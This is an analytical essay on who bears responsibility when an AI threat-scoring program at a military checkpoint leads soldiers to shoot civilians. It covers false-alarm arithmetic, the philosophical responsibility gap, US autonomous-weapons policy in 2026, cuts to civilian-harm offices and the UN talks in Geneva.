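Using one program at every checkpoint could turn a series of separate mistakes into a policy. Suppose a program guards every checkpoint in a city where 411 suicide bombers attack in a year, as many as the US military counted in all of Iraq in 2005. If the program stops every bomber, but only one in five of the cars it shoots at contains one, it also shoots at about 1,600 harmless cars. If each of those cars holds two people, and stopping a bomber saves eight lives, the policy kills as many people as it saves. A soldier who fires on a 20% chance never has to state that number, but an official who approved the program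 would have to accept it in advance or avoid asking what it was.

The official could hardly say afterwards that the deaths were unexpected. He would have a weaker defence than officials who approve roads and medicines knowing that some people will die, because drivers at a foreign checkpoint bear much of the risk and have no say in who sets the threshold. A written 20% rule could also conflict with the law of war, under which soldiers should presume in cases of doubt that a person is a civilian. Lawyers would disagree about how this presumption applies in self-defence, but a written number would give them a specific rule to assess.

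Recording the threshold isn't enough to make someone answerable for the false alarms. If a program gives cars a "threat score" between 0 and 1, a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of attack unless someone has checked the scores against what happened. A commander could therefore set the threshold at 0.9 without knowing how many harmless drivers would die as a result. The record would also have to include how often the program wrongly flagged harmless cars in tests, and who decided that rate was acceptable.

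### What logs could settle

Good records could also have settled some of the disputes in the older cases. A time-stamped video with speed measurements would probably have shown how fast Calipari's car was going and when the gunner turned on his light. For the Jaloud shooting, a log of each shot could have replaced the missing list. The recordings from the USS Vincennes served this purpose in 1988.

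But a program's log is useful only if the army keeps it and lets outsiders see it. The video that disproved the Israeli military's first account of the Rafah shooting came from a dead medic's phone. An army that controls the only recording can classify it unless it clears the soldiers. A log may also be wrong about the most important fact. If the program mistakes a shovel for a rifle, the log will record a rifle, so investigators need the original images as well as the program's labels.

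### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines could leave nobody to blame at all. In 2004 Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict or control what it does, but a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument runs roughly as follows:

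1. Waging war justly requires that we can hold someone responsible for the deaths of civilians.
2. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned that the machine might attack the wrong people and could not predict when.
3. It would be unfair to blame the commander if the machine chose the target and he could not control its choice.
4. Blaming the machine is pointless, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
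5. Armies should therefore not use such machines.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that engineers already deal with individual failures that nobody can predict. An authority decides how reliable a bridge must be, and the builders are to blame if it falls short. If a bridge that meets the standard collapses in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is to blame. On this view, an army could set a tolerable rate of error for a weapon, and people would answer for setting it too high or for failing to meet it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a commander could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. This would make him more careful, but it seems odd that his agreement could justify punishing him for a death he could not have foreseen.

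Simpson and Müller's reply works well for a checkpoint program, whose individual errors can't be predicted but whose total number of errors can. It works less well if the army that runs the tests also sets the tolerable error rate and keeps the results secret.

Sparrow's first premise is that a just war requires someone to blame for each civilian death. A death caused by a gunner's honest and reasonable mistake fails that requirement too. Sparrow could answer that the gunner is still responsible in a weaker sense, because he has to explain himself and investigators excuse him only after hearing his reasons. A machine does differ in this respect, because the people who approved it would have to do the explaining.

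### Following one shooting

Suppose a program at a checkpoint marks an approaching car as "hostile" when it is 140 metres away and travelling at 55 mph. The operator has less than six seconds to decide whether to shoot. He fires and kills a man who was driving his wife to hospital.

The operator can say that he honestly believed the label. Whether his belief was reasonable depends on what the army had told him about the program. Firing on the label alone was unreasonable if he knew that only one flag in 1,000 was right, but he has a good defence if his instructors said the program was 99% accurate and never mentioned the false alarms. Even then, he may get most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure in an automated system that he had little control over.

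The **commander** chose the site, the threshold and the system, and perhaps decided against speed bumps. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. A criminal case against the commander would still be difficult. International law makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a program can't commit a crime and an honest operator probably hasn't committed one either. Prosecutors would have to prove his own fault, for instance that he knew the program kept flagging cars on the way to the hospital and left it running. The army could reprimand him on weaker evidence, though it punished nobody after the Kabul drone strike.

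The **developer** may have trained the program on soldiers' unreliable reports or tested it only on actors. If the widow sued the developer in an American court, she would probably lose. Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued both the United States and companies that had worked on the Aegis system, and in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because the deaths arose from combat. The developer faces a greater risk from its customer, the government, which could cancel the contract or sue for fraud if the developer hid bad test results.

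The **state** is the easiest to hold responsible in principle. International law attributes to a state what its armed forces do, whichever soldier or program made the mistake. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, which she called "war torts", even if nobody intended them. But it is hard to find a court that can hear such a case. A state can also pay without explaining anything, so its duty to investigate matters at least as much as its duty to pay.

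If the army removed the operator and let the program fire, the other three would still have made the same decisions. The larger risk is that each would blame the others. The army could reduce that risk by naming, before using the system, who approved the threshold and who accepted the test results.

### American rules in late 2026

The Pentagon already requires officials to sign off on certain weapons. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last known to have changed in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops can use them. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent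 military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver to its defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons.

The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select objects and not people. It is unclear whether a checkpoint gun that fired at cars would qualify, because a suspected car bomb is an object with a person inside. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons, so the public can't look to past decisions for an answer.

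The rules may soon loosen. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are setting up a command for autonomous warfare, which Hegseth proposed in the autumn.

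The offices that might notice a pattern of mistaken shootings have shrunk. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce harm to civilians and respond to it better. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the department had made real progress by February 2025, when officials proposed major changes. Hegseth had not announced a decision on them by April 2026, but parts of the department stopped funding a shared data system, and many of the specialist staff left or moved to other work. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

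One of the offices affected was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required by law. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that law (Army Times, 2026, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). The center went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*). Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike. The center was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant could help nine people review more files, but it can't interview a driver's widow or replace a database that no longer exists.

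Senior officers had opposed the cuts. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, describe a poll in early 2025 in which Hegseth offered commanders three ways to reduce the programme. Nine chose the one that kept the most of it, and two asked to keep it all. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme. The next month the United States stayed away from a multinational group's meeting on protecting civilians, though it had helped to found the group, according to Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

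### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Before the conference of November 2026, seven countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

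On 21 November the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". She admitted that it could also be viewed less favourably. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

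Even a strong treaty might not cover the shooting in the example, because a human operator fired. The treaty talks are about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but a "hostile" label on a soldier's screen is only advice. An army could comply with a ban on autonomous weapons and still give its gunners six seconds to decide whether the label was right.
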